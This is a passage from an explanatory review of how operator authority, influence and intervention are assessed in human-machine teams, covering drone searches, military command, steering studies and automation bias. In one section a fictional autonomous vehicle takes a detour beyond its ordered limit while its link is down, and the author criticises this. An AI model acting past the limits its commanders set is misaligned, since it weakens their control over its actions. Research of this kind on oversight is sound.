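*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display that combines several of these features for fighter pilots who will manage a group of drones while flying. Planning software gathers information and computes plans. The pilot sets the objectives and priorities, monitors progress, chooses between plans and can adapt them.

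The display arranges information in five levels of detail. The top level shows the expected success of the mission. The second shows how well the plan meets the objectives and how risky it is, and the third uses icons to show matters such as timing and danger to the drones. These three levels are always visible. The pilot can open the two lower levels for details as specific as the state of an engine. Grey icons indicate no problem, yellow a moderate problem and red a serious one.

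In one example, a missile battery appears near an airfield that eight drones are about to attack. The icons for tasks and for danger to the drones turn red, and the software proposes two new plans. The pilot can see both beside the current plan, with the same icons and bars for each. The pilot can also compare on the map which drone would attack which target.

The score at the top of the display may depend on how the software weights objectives against safety. In another of the examples, a plan that meets 60% of the objectives at 80% risk has an expected success of 40%. Ernst and colleagues say only that the two lower figures add up to the top one, but 40% is consistent with an average of 60% for objectives and 20% for safety, taking safety as 100% minus risk. Suppose the software scores all plans in this way. Plan A meets 90% of the objectives at 70% risk, and plan B meets 60% at 30% risk.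 A scores 60% and B scores 65%. If the objectives counted twice as much as safety, A would score 70% and B about 63%. Whoever sets the weights could therefore decide which plan looks better before the pilot has seen either. A pilot who has authority over priorities needs a control for the weights, or at least enough time to examine the figures below the top score.

Several fighter pilots helped develop the concept, and earlier displays built on the same principles did well in simulator studies with airline and drone pilots. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated this display with fighter pilots.

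### Command by intent or direct intervention

*Meaningful Human Command* argues that military operators should move from supervising machines to commanding them. It favours orders that leave the method open, following mission command, the principle many Western armies already use to direct their soldiers. Hepworth, Assaad and their co-authors contrast this with "meaningful human control", which they describe as direct oversight by a person who understands the system and can intervene in time.

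Their two main reasons are that continuous supervision needs a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows a machine to its supervisor's speed. They also think it pointless to build autonomous machines and then restrict them so that a person can control every step.

In a fictional example of such an order, a robotic vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander chooses one of three routes that it proposes. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, to report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. Slowing down adds 2 to 3% to the journey time, which is within its limit, so it slows down and informs the commander. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour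 would add 7%, and the message asking about it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the link returns partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative a commander would want from a soldier. But the vehicle also exceeded a limit, and the operator approved the action only after it had begun. The limit was two minutes on a 40-minute journey and the detour took two minutes and 48 seconds, so the breach was small. However, the order did not cover what to do if the link failed, so the vehicle's own software determined the response, and it could have done the same for a much longer detour. A commander could keep that decision by adding a line to the order, such as "if you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%".

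In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) lists three ways to control a weapon: limiting what it may attack, limiting where and when people use it, and keeping a person in contact with it during use. An interface lets that person monitor the weapon and override it if the other limits fail or if conditions no longer match the assumptions behind them. Puscas adds that this works only if the interface is easy to use and the operator has had enough training, and that both are harder to achieve as weapons become more complex.

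The disagreement is narrower than the two terms suggest. A stop button is useless when the link is down, so the operator then has only a well-written order to rely on, but having given that order is no reason to remove the button when the link is up. Hepworth and colleagues want commander and machine to keep communicating, and the commander in their example still receives reports. The hose task is better evidence because it comes from a working system, though a simulated one. Its operator directed the arm almost entirely through a convenient high-level command but still needed to control individual joints in three of five runs.

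## How are interface designs compared using these classifications?

If a rescue service tests the veto and approval versions of the search-drone interface, counting the missing people found with each may not show which is better, because few people go missing in any one area and a search can succeed by luck or despite a poor interface. To explain the results, evaluators also need to know what authority each design gives the operator, whether operators exercise it and what difference that makes.

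### An evaluation in six steps

1. List the decisions. The list covers every point at which a person or the software makes a choice, including choices that never reach the screen. In the drone search, one of these is the software's decision not to propose a pass over 800 of the 1,000 cells. A log would miss it if the engineers had not thought to record it.
2. Classify the authority that the operator holds in each decision. Evaluators check the rules, the commands and the timing, with as many proposals arriving at once as the operator will ever face. This reveals commands that fail under load, which operators may never have noticed if they haven't needed them.
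3. Log the exercise of authority, including decisions to let the machine proceed. Two operators with identical authority may differ completely here.
4. Plant known machine errors. A log can show that the operator cancelled 20 passes, but not that they were the right 20. When evaluators have planted the errors, they know the right answers.
5. Measure influence, either with the human share or by rerunning a simulated search without the operator's commands. An operator may catch an error and still change nothing, for example because the software proposes the same pass again.
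6. Measure the team's results separately, such as the time taken to find the person. An operator might catch every planted error so slowly that the drones run out of battery.

Evaluators can finish the list and the classification before they recruit any operators, so they can avoid wasting effort on measuring how often people use a button that doesn't work.

### What test guidance measures

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has one of the longest lists of measures. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) sort them into capability (what the team can do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (the results). They warn that mission outcomes alone cannot reveal a team's weak points, because a person or machine may perform badly even when the outcome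 is good.

Their list includes influence, which they define as one team member's ability to get a response from the others, but it has no separate entry for authority. The closest entry, "hierarchical relationships", combines the team's command structure with the direction in which influence flows, so it could blur the difference between a commander whom nobody obeys and a trainee whom everybody copies. The list also only partly covers the exercise of authority. It includes "intervention", the extent to which teammates affect each other's actions, and has other entries for attention. If an operator did not intervene, an evaluator would have to infer from the attention measures whether the operator had considered the case.

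The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from MITRE, another American non-profit organisation, is stronger on authority. It provides general requirements for engineers to adapt. Under the heading "Human Operator Privilege over System Control", it requires that the operator be able to stop, redirect and override the automation, and to exceed its normal operating limits when the operator judges this necessary. The automation must also draw attention to a problem early enough for the operator to intervene effectively, though engineers have to work out how many seconds that means.

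To evaluate an existing system, the guide recommends interviewing its users. McDermott and colleagues had first tried a written questionnaire, in a 2017 trial of Advanced IMPACT, a version of the IMPACT control station, but the answers became shorter and less useful as it went on. They still learned that operators could quickly pause or cancel a play, but needed an easier way to move vehicles from one play to another. Plays that the software started by itself appeared on the list, and operators had to investigate why. Evaluators can use such answers to identify an awkward or missing command, but not to establish how often operators would use a better one or what it would change.

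*Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024), published by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, considers teams in which several people direct several drones. It calls for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness, to ensure that these teams work efficiently and keep adequate oversight of their autonomous systems. Efficiency and oversight can conflict. A well-coordinated team might get through its proposals quickly because each member assumes that someone else has checked them. Measures of the whole team would also not show which person could stop which drone.

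More recent guidance has similar gaps. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends testing interfaces with people early in development, and concentrates on interaction, teaming and whether operators trust the system as much as its performance warrants. But an operator can trust a system the right amount and still have no way to stop it.

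Guidance for software agents in finance comes closer to the six steps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats human approval as a claim that needs evidence, because if people approve everything as a formality, the software has more autonomy than its settings suggest. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen displays the consequences. Evaluators also plant faulty proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm.

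### Two ways to share a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares two interfaces for partly automated cars. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the steering wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel the automation's force. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver pushes firmly enough, the automation stops steering, then gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

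Twenty-four people from Delft University of Technology drove a simulated car along a rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. Each person drove once without automation and four times with each interface. In all eight automated drives, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the car would crash unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might make such mistakes and that they would need to intervene.

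| Measurement | What it is evidence of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of takeovers | Exercise | More with shared control |
| Time from the start of the failure to the driver's response | Exercise | Shorter with shared control |
| Distance from the automation's planned path | Influence | No significant difference |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Team result | Longer, and so safer, with shared control |

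The experiment mainly answered the question about exercise, and even that comparison is imperfect. A takeover was counted under traded control when the driver pushed hard enough to disengage the automation, and under shared control when the driver and the automation began to push against each other. The two interfaces also had different rules for when a response began. These definitions may account for some of the differences in takeovers and response times.

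The evidence on influence is weaker. George and colleagues averaged the distance from the planned path over a whole drive of about 100 seconds, so a two-second swerve that saved the motorcyclist would hardly affect it. They set authority themselves, through their instructions and the design of the steering, so they did not test it. They asked whether drivers felt they had sufficient control, but drivers gave higher ratings when they had responded more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. George and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel in control when they can do little to affect the outcome.

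Other evaluations measure only the team's results. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) reports a tablet experiment in which participants got at least one of the 20 robots to within 12 metres of the target in 98% of 186 tasks. But the robots could also search without help, and the experiment had no second interface and no runs without an operator, so the 98% does not show what the operator or the tablet contributed. A team can also do better on one measure and worse on another. Robots finished closer to the target when the hazards moved about than when they spread from one point, but moving hazards disabled more of them (a median of 7, compared with 4.5).

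### Planting errors

An operator who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend scoring false alarms as well as misses. The two can be combined into a measure of sensitivity, the same quantity that Douer and Meyer used to describe the skill of operators and machines:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

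The hit rate is the proportion of faulty proposals that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of sound proposals that the operator rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is 0 for an operator who rejects 90% of both kinds, and about 2.6 for one who rejects 90% of the faulty proposals and 10% of the sound ones.

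Some planted errors should be harmless. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 73 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. Software recommended the wrong vehicle in 20% of the missions. In 10% of the missions where it recommended the right one, it still made a small calculation mistake. Participants who rejected the advice whenever they saw a mistake would have got those missions wrong, so the design tests whether people can judge which mistakes matter.

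In one version of the interface, participants could choose whether to see how the software had reached its recommendation. Across this experiment and a second one, they chose to see this explanation in 41% of missions, more often when the mission seemed difficult. Having this choice did not make their decisions more accurate. An evaluation that counted only how often people opened the explanation would not have detected this lack of benefit.

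An interface can also improve operators' results while making them worse at checking the system. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task, with recommendations in half of the missions. Participants chose vehicles faster and more accurately with recommendations, but those who also saw the system's calculations became worse at telling whether the calculations were correct. A designer seeking better results would include the recommendations, but would have reason to hesitate if the operator were expected to notice faulty calculations.

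When an operator misses a planted error, evaluators still have to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates whether the necessary information was available from whether the operator detected it. If an operator approves a pass across a power line because the map doesn't show power lines, the fault is in the interface, and more training in reading the map will not help.

### The two search-drone interfaces

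In the veto version of the drone search, the operator considers 80 of the 200 proposals and cancels 20. Suppose that in the approval version the operator opens 180 proposals, approves 150 and refuses 30. The other 20 are still unanswered when the search ends. Assume for simplicity that the operator considers every proposal they open.

| | Veto version | Approval version |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's authority when four proposals arrive together | Usable for any one of the four | Usable for all four |
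| Proposals considered | 80 (40%) | 180 (90%) |
| Proposals turned down | 20 | 30 |
| Proposals never considered | 120, all flown | 20, none flown |
| Passes flown | 180 | 150 |
| Human share | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Douer and Meyer's formula defines the human share for the approval version as the fraction of the uncertainty about the passes that remains once the proposals are known. Of the 1,000 cells, 150 now have a pass, 50 have a proposal but no pass, and 800 have neither. The joint entropy of proposals and passes is 0.884 bits, and subtracting the 0.722 bits for the proposals leaves 0.162. The drones fly over 15% of the cells, so the entropy of the passes is 0.610 bits and the human share is 0.162 ÷ 0.610, or about 0.27.

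The share has nearly doubled, but 20 of the 50 passes not flown are backlog, meaning proposals that the operator never answered. If those 20 had gone ahead, the share would have been 0.19, so backlog accounts for more than half of the increase.

The approval version gives the operator more authority and has a higher human share, but neither makes it the better design. An operator who approved every proposal without reading it would have the same authority. The human share rises with each unanswered proposal, even if the missing person is in the proposed cell. The approval version also does better on the consideration rate, but that rate does not measure whether the operator made good decisions.

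Evaluators could settle the matter by planting errors. Suppose they run both versions in a simulator and make 20 of the 200 proposed passes dangerous by having each one cross a power line. The operators turn down as many proposals as before and leave as many unanswered.

| Outcome | Version | Dangerous passes flown (of 20) | Sound passes flown (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Veto | 2 | 178 |
| A | Approval | 6 | 144 |
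| B | Veto | 12 | 168 |
| B | Approval | 0 | 150 |

The human shares are 0.14 and 0.27 in both outcomes, because the formula treats dangerous and sound passes the same. In outcome A, the veto version is better in both respects. This might happen if its operator concentrated on proposals near power lines, while the operator of the approval version clicked through a long queue.

In outcome B, the approval version prevents 12 more dangerous passes but loses 18 more sound ones, so it is better only if a dangerous pass does more than 1.5 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. The evaluators should also check how it prevented all 20 dangerous passes. If the operator refused 18 and the other two did not go ahead only because they were left unanswered in the backlog, the operator's hit rate is 90%.

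Evaluators could also test how operators handle omissions, for example by placing an orange jacket in a cell where the software proposes no pass. Operators of both versions would fail this test however alert they were, because neither interface has a command for adding a pass. Evaluators could have learned this without a flight by classifying the authority each interface gives its operator.

### Coders, laboratories and rare events

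Two coders may classify the same interface differently. For the search drones' minimum height, one might record the operator's authority as "none" because the rule forbids the operator to change it, and the other as "usable" because the unlocked menu still allows it. They need to agree on a definition of authority before they start.

Measuring agreement is also less simple than it looks. George and colleagues asked their drivers open questions, and two coders judged whether each of 57 factors was present in the answers. They agreed on 38, or 67%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

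kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One coder marked 47 factors as present and the other marked 48. Two people who marked that many at random would agree 72% of the time. These coders agreed less often than that, so kappa is −0.20. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement at 28% and gives a score of 0.54. The two scores differ so much because each coder marked almost every factor "present", and they never both marked the same factor "absent". Coders could have the same problem with an interface on which nearly every command works. Publishing the counts of each kind of agreement and disagreement alongside the score would let readers see this.

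McDermott and colleagues note that engineers writing requirements seldom have time to formally check agreement between reviewers, though they may need to if the reviewers interpret the categories very differently. As a quicker precaution, McDermott and colleagues suggest that all the coders work through one document together before dividing up the rest.

Laboratory tasks also differ from ordinary driving. George and colleagues' drivers had no pedals, faced no physical danger and met a failure in every automated drive, or about once every 100 seconds. The frequent failures probably made them more alert than someone whose car has worked without fault for a year. Long, uneventful journeys could also change how the interfaces compare, since traded control gives an inattentive driver less to do.

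Real errors may be too rare to study. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, the rescue service would need about 500 searches of 200 proposals each to collect 100 dangerous ones. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate can be about 0.25. With 400 sound cases, it falls to 0.16.

Small tests can easily miss a difference between interfaces. In an experiment from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right and was wrong in only eight trials. Participants followed its wrong advice 61% of the time when the interface gave more explanation and 51% when it gave less. The difference was not statistically significant, but that gives little reason to think the interfaces were equally good, because the reported standard errors are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 8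 points in the opposite direction to 26 points in the observed one.

Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but teaches operators to expect them. Evaluators can compromise by spreading the errors among many operators. If 50 operators each see two dangerous proposals among 200, the evaluators collect 100 error cases while 99% of each operator's proposals remain sound. They learn about the average operator but very little about any individual. As Gan and Gan point out, planted errors measure only how well operators detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. For example, an operator who spots every power line may still approve a pass that drives cattle onto a road.

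## Does more operator authority improve team performance?

Teams often do better when the operator makes fewer detailed decisions. An operator's decisions help most when they add something the machine lacks, such as knowledge that part of a map is unexplored. But few experiments change authority alone. An interface that takes a decision away from the operator may also give the machine a new skill or leave the operator with more free time, and either could explain a better result.

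### Herding a simulated flock

A person can move a group that cannot take orders, such as birds near a runway, by sending in something the group avoids. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) compared two ways to direct a robot that herds like a sheepdog. In virtual reality, 24 people had 90 seconds to drive as many of 25 simulated animals as they could into a pen. The animals stayed together, matched their neighbours' direction and moved away from the robot.

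Everyone used both interfaces, in an order that varied from person to person. In one, they steered the robot with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four commands: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. With the buttons, the robot planned its own path and followed each command until it received another.

The "drive" command shows how much of the work moved to the software. At every moment, the software finds the centre of the flock, C, and the distance from there to the edge, R. It then sends the robot to this position:

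P = C − (R + d)û

Here û is the direction from the flock to the pen, and d is a gap that keeps the robot from scattering the animals. If the flock's centre is 20 metres from the pen, R is 5 metres and d is 2 metres, the robot goes to a point 7 metres behind the centre and 27 metres from the pen. A person with a joystick has to judge this position by eye as the flock moves.

Participants penned an average of 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the work as less demanding with the commands, at 9.7 on a 21-point scale compared with 11.9 for the joystick. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared of 0.77 for animals penned and 0.59 for workload. Partial eta squared is the fraction of the variation that the interface explains after excluding variation due to the other conditions and to stable differences between people.

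Yadav and colleagues expected the commands to help most with a loose flock, which is harder to herd. The advantage did not differ significantly between loose and tight flocks (p = 0.133), so the experiment gives little support to their suggestion that joystick steering is more sensitive to how loose the flock is.

Operators using the commands still chose the task, but they lost authority over the robot's path and its distance from the flock. One participant thought the robot circled too tightly but had no way to widen the arc. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick despite scoring lower with it, and 14 wanted a combination of the joystick and the commands.

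The experiment also changed what the machine could do. The software knew the exact positions of the pen and every animal, and had a good built-in herding method. Every run had an operator, so the results don't measure how much the operator influenced the outcome. A program that chose between the four commands on its own might have penned as many animals or more.

A similar change brought much smaller benefits in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, a 2025 pilot study at the US Military Academy by Aldridge, Errico and colleagues. The 22 participants moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines. In one version, they placed a waypoint for each robot at each line, or 12 in all. In the other, they placed one per line for the whole team, and the robots arranged themselves.

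With team waypoints, participants answered 93% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 88% when they placed every robot. Time taken and workload did not differ significantly. The robots scored 12 out of 12 for their formation with team waypoints and 9.5 without, but the 12 was guaranteed because the software always kept a perfect wedge.

Even the gain in awareness has another possible explanation. Participants placed the team waypoints before the robots set off, but placed the individual ones during the mission, while the researchers were asking questions. The two versions also used different programs. The timing of the work may have mattered more than the operator's reduced authority over each robot's position.

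### Directing a teammate or sharing the work

An older experiment from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, first reported in 2019, changed authority more directly. It compared two ways for an operator and a teammate to divide the work of defending a simulated base with uncrewed vehicles. The 24 people who tried Frost and colleagues' task list did so as part of this experiment. In the operator-driven structure, the operator supervised the teammate. In the role-driven structure, the two worked as a team with separate roles.

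Each participant completed four 30-minute missions, using both structures at two levels of complexity. The role-driven teams did better on every measure of team performance, and their operators reported less workload. Half of the participants had a human teammate and half had an automated one, but the type of teammate made no difference to team performance. Pairs of humans communicated more, and participants rated human teammates as more trustworthy and reliable. Each group had only 12 people, so the equal performance is weak evidence that the two kinds of teammate are equally good.

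Separate roles also remove much of the work of assigning tasks, which may explain the improvement better than equality does. Suppose a colleague helps the operator of the search drones check proposals. If assigning each of the 200 proposals takes two seconds, the operator spends 6 minutes and 40 seconds on assignments. Agreeing that the colleague will check everything north of the river takes a few seconds. The operator then has more time to read proposals, but no longer has the authority to assign them individually.

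Yadav and colleagues' experiment partly agrees with the older result, because operators again did better when they had fewer detailed decisions to make. But the robot helper always waited for the operator to choose its task, so it was never an equal teammate.

### Four levels of automation

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues varied how much help people got from software in identifying soldiers in images from four simulated drones. Their analysis covers 41 people, who each flew a five-minute mission at every level of help. Participants labelled each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, then chose a route free of enemies for a convoy.

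| Condition | What the software did after finding a target | Result if the participant did nothing | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Left the label to the participant | No label | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | No label | 0 |
| Consent | Filled in a label for approval | Label unconfirmed | 1 |
| Veto | Recorded a label | The software's label stood | 2 |

Participants identified more targets correctly in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. They also reported less stress and a lower workload. The effects were much smaller than in the herding experiment, with effect sizes of 0.13 for performance, 0.12 for workload and 0.21 for stress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. In a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, which Rebensky and colleagues cite, asking for consent worked better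 than manual control and high automation.

The default explains at least part of the improvement. The software correctly labelled 22 of the 24 targets it found, so a participant who did nothing would have had 92% of those labels right in the veto condition and none in the manual condition.

The operators' checking got worse as automation increased. At each higher level, more participants left the software's wrong labels uncorrected, with the most in the veto condition. Participants in that condition were also the least likely to find targets the drones had missed. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, participants' choices similarly improved while their checking got worse.

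Rebensky and colleagues use "veto" to mean reversing a decision the software has already made, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. An operator can correct a map label later, but cannot undo a drone's low pass, because the drone has already flown it by the time the operator reviews it.

Participants had final authority over labels in all four conditions. The experiment varied the default and how often participants had to exercise that authority. It did not measure influence separately. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people with unusual levels of trust. They judged trust partly by how many pictures people took themselves, so the exclusions may have removed some of those who relied least on the software.

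People's route choices were too similar across conditions to rank the conditions, since at most four people chose an unsafe route in any of them. Participants rated advice the least effective condition, even though it was the only one in which everyone chose a safe route.

### When interventions helped a search and when they hurt

Researchers can make simulated machines as accurate as they like, but Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) used real ones in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They sent three or four ground robots through an outdoor course in Brisbane to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin, in 30 minutes. The task came from an underground search competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

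The operators were two experts, each with about 100 earlier runs. On each of three courses, each operator first did a run in which they could direct the robots, then one in which the robots explored by themselves. In the second run, the operator still had to approve every report of an object, because the robots raised many false alarms, but could not correct the object's label or location. The two conditions therefore differed in authority over reports as well as over movement.

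| Pair of runs | Objects found with the operator directing | Objects found by the robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 and 81 out of 96. The 81 is for the robots alone, but their run-by-run results add up to 79. The 81 appears to include two objects that arrived after time ran out on course 2.

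Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of runs. In the autonomous run, a robot got through a narrow gap left by an obstacle and then stopped exploring, because its software had not generated a task for the area beyond. The operator said that steering it a little further, or placing a couple of waypoints, would have solved the problem. Without this pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

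When operators were allowed to direct the robots, they rarely steered by hand, averaging about two minutes in a 30-minute run. For 70% of the time, the robots worked in a mode where the operator could assign tasks or mark areas as important and the software handled the rest. The directed teams covered about 11% more ground in total. In four earlier runs in natural caves, operators steered by hand only 3.6% of the time, and sending robots to new areas led to two more finds. However, there were no autonomous cave runs for comparison.

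Directing the robots didn't always help. In the last pair of runs, the robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner on their own than when directed, and the operator thought they had covered the course faster. One operator also recalled a cave run outside the experiment in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy, took control and caused robots to roll over, damaging them. In the experiment itself, safety problems stopped robots twice in the directed runs and three times in the autonomous ones, which is too few to compare.

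Operators' urge to intervene did not always mean that intervening would help. In the directed run of the pair with the largest difference, the operator wanted to step in more often than the day before, but wasn't sure whether the cause was a harder course or a bad mood brought on by trouble with the robots. After another run, an operator said they had given the robots a few hints that probably weren't needed.

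In the autonomous runs, the operator had no authority over where the robots went. This makes the comparison clearer than most, but six pairs of runs by two experts are a small sample. The robots' software is also several years old, and newer robots may need less help with narrow gaps. Jiang and colleagues still got mixed results in a more recent experiment, in which the robot did better alone than with human help in one of the tunnels.

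### What a decision adds and what it costs

An operator's decision can improve a search by adding information, but it can also interrupt a plan that was working. Suppose a drone passes over a different cell every minute, and each pass has a 0.2% chance of finding the missing person. A relative then calls to say that the person often visits a quarry three minutes' flight away, which raises the chance for each pass over the quarry to 1%. The operator must decide what the drone does for the next ten minutes.

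- If it carries on, it makes ten passes, with a total chance of 2%.
- If it goes to the quarry, it loses three minutes to the flight and makes seven passes there, with a total chance of 7%.
- If it first hovers for two minutes while the operator decides, it makes five passes at the quarry, with a total chance of 5%.

If nobody had rung and the operator had chosen the quarry on a hunch, a pass there would be no more likely to succeed than any other. The seven passes would then have only a 1.4% chance of success in total, and the intervention would have made the search worse. Without the two-minute delay, the diversion is worthwhile only if each pass at the quarry has more than about a 0.29% chance of success.

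Robinson and colleagues' results fit this account. At the narrow gap, the operator knew that a large area was unexplored, information the robot's software lacked. In the last pair of runs, the robots had already divided the course sensibly, so the operator had little to add. Some interventions also help by saving time. For example, an operator could drive a robot in a straight line at full speed, while the autonomous software had to plan and travelled more slowly.

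Authority to direct robots can delay an operator's review of what they find. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detected object when they were directing the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots explored alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it when directing, compared with 31 seconds when the robots explored alone. The extra work of directing probably accounts for some of the delay. But the autonomous run always came second, when the operator had already seen the objects on that course, so familiarity may have sped up those reviews.

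The operators also rated the directed runs as more demanding, which matters more when an operator has another job to do. Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, had 16 people collect treasure in a virtual city while pursuers chased them. Three drones could reveal where other people were. In different rounds, players had no drones, set a path for each drone, shaded areas for the drones to search, shared control with the software, or let the drones operate on their own.

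Under shared control, the drones gave equal weight to the player's shaded areas and the software's own priorities. The player knew where the treasure was, while the software tracked the player's blind spots and anyone the drones had found. Players gave significantly fewer commands under shared control than when they set paths or shaded areas without the software's help.

The effect on scores was less clear. The eight experienced gamers did slightly better with shared control and the eight novices did best with fully autonomous drones, but most differences were not significant. Popović and colleagues report a p-value of 0.017 for the finding that the best kind of control depended on experience. The test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.066, so one of the two reported numbers must be wrong. The experiment changed authority over the drones, the number of commands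 players gave and the information guiding the drones together, so it can't separate their effects.

Workload may also depend on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms. In each clip one drone vanished, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The swarms had 4 to 24 drones, and the number could change from one clip to the next.

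When a swarm had shrunk slightly since the previous clip, viewers tended to find it at least as demanding as a swarm that had been that size all along. When it had grown slightly, they tended to find it equally or less demanding. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. After changes of eight drones or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell if the swarm had grown and rose if it had shrunk.

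Larger changes shifted workload less from its usual level, the opposite of what Hunt and colleagues had predicted. They still count the prediction as supported and suggest that a large change resets the viewer's state of mind. They report no significance tests, so some of the pattern may be chance.

If the effect is real, landing two drones from a large group might not immediately relieve a busy operator. But the viewers in this experiment had no authority over the drones, so the results concern only the effort of watching a swarm.

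## What happens when authority and influence come apart?

A mismatch occurs when a party has much less or much more influence than authority. The two kinds often occur together. For example, the operator of the search drones may have the right to cancel any pass but never affect where the drones fly. Something else then determines their routes, usually planning software with no formal authority.

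### How operators lose influence

People who receive automated advice often rely on it instead of looking for evidence themselves, a habit psychologists call automation bias. They may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss something because the machine did not alert them to it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed wrong advice 51% to 61% of the time. Some might have chosen the wrong manoeuvre without any advice, so bias may not explain all of these errors. If 20% would have done so, the advice would account for 31 to 41 percentage points.

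Adding explanations and confidence scores to a machine's advice has not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research teams that include AI.

Loss of practice takes effect more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator keeps some of the hardest work. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, after months without the daily practice that maintains their skills. Bainbridge also pointed out that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it can hardly expect a person to recognise which of those decisions are wrong.

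Some recent figures on lost practice come from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost practice may explain part of the fall. An operator whose skills have declined also has good reason to trust the machine more, and so gets even less practice.

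An operator can also simply have too many decisions to make. The largest share of cases that a team can consider is:

largest share = (operators × working time) ÷ (cases × time per case)

If 200 proposals for low passes arrive in ten minutes and each takes four seconds to read, one operator can read at most 150 of them, or 75%. Other duties, such as directing the robots in Robinson and colleagues' search, lower that limit.

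Finally, the operator may have no independent information. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2022) describes an imaginary employer whose software scores job applicants on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. The employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, but receives no explanation of the scores. A manager who sees only a score of 81 has no grounds for thinking it should have been 60. The manager could still reject the applicant, but would be guessing.

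### Blame without control

An organisation may hold a person responsible for a result without giving them the authority to affect it. Safety researchers call this a responsibility-authority double bind. Suppose the rescue service makes the drone operator answerable for every pass. Four proposals arrive together, and each pass will reach a power line within seconds of starting, too soon for the "hover" command to help. The operator has time to cancel only one pass, and can stop the other three only by landing the whole fleet, which ends the search. The service could then blame the operator for not landing the fleet if a drone hits a wire, or for landing it if the missing person dies while the drones are on the ground.

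Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply Flemisch and colleagues' rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. They describe several ways this rule can be broken while a person remains formally in charge. For example, a car may alert its driver only at the last second, or a driver may lose the skill to take over. They warn against making scapegoats of people in such positions.

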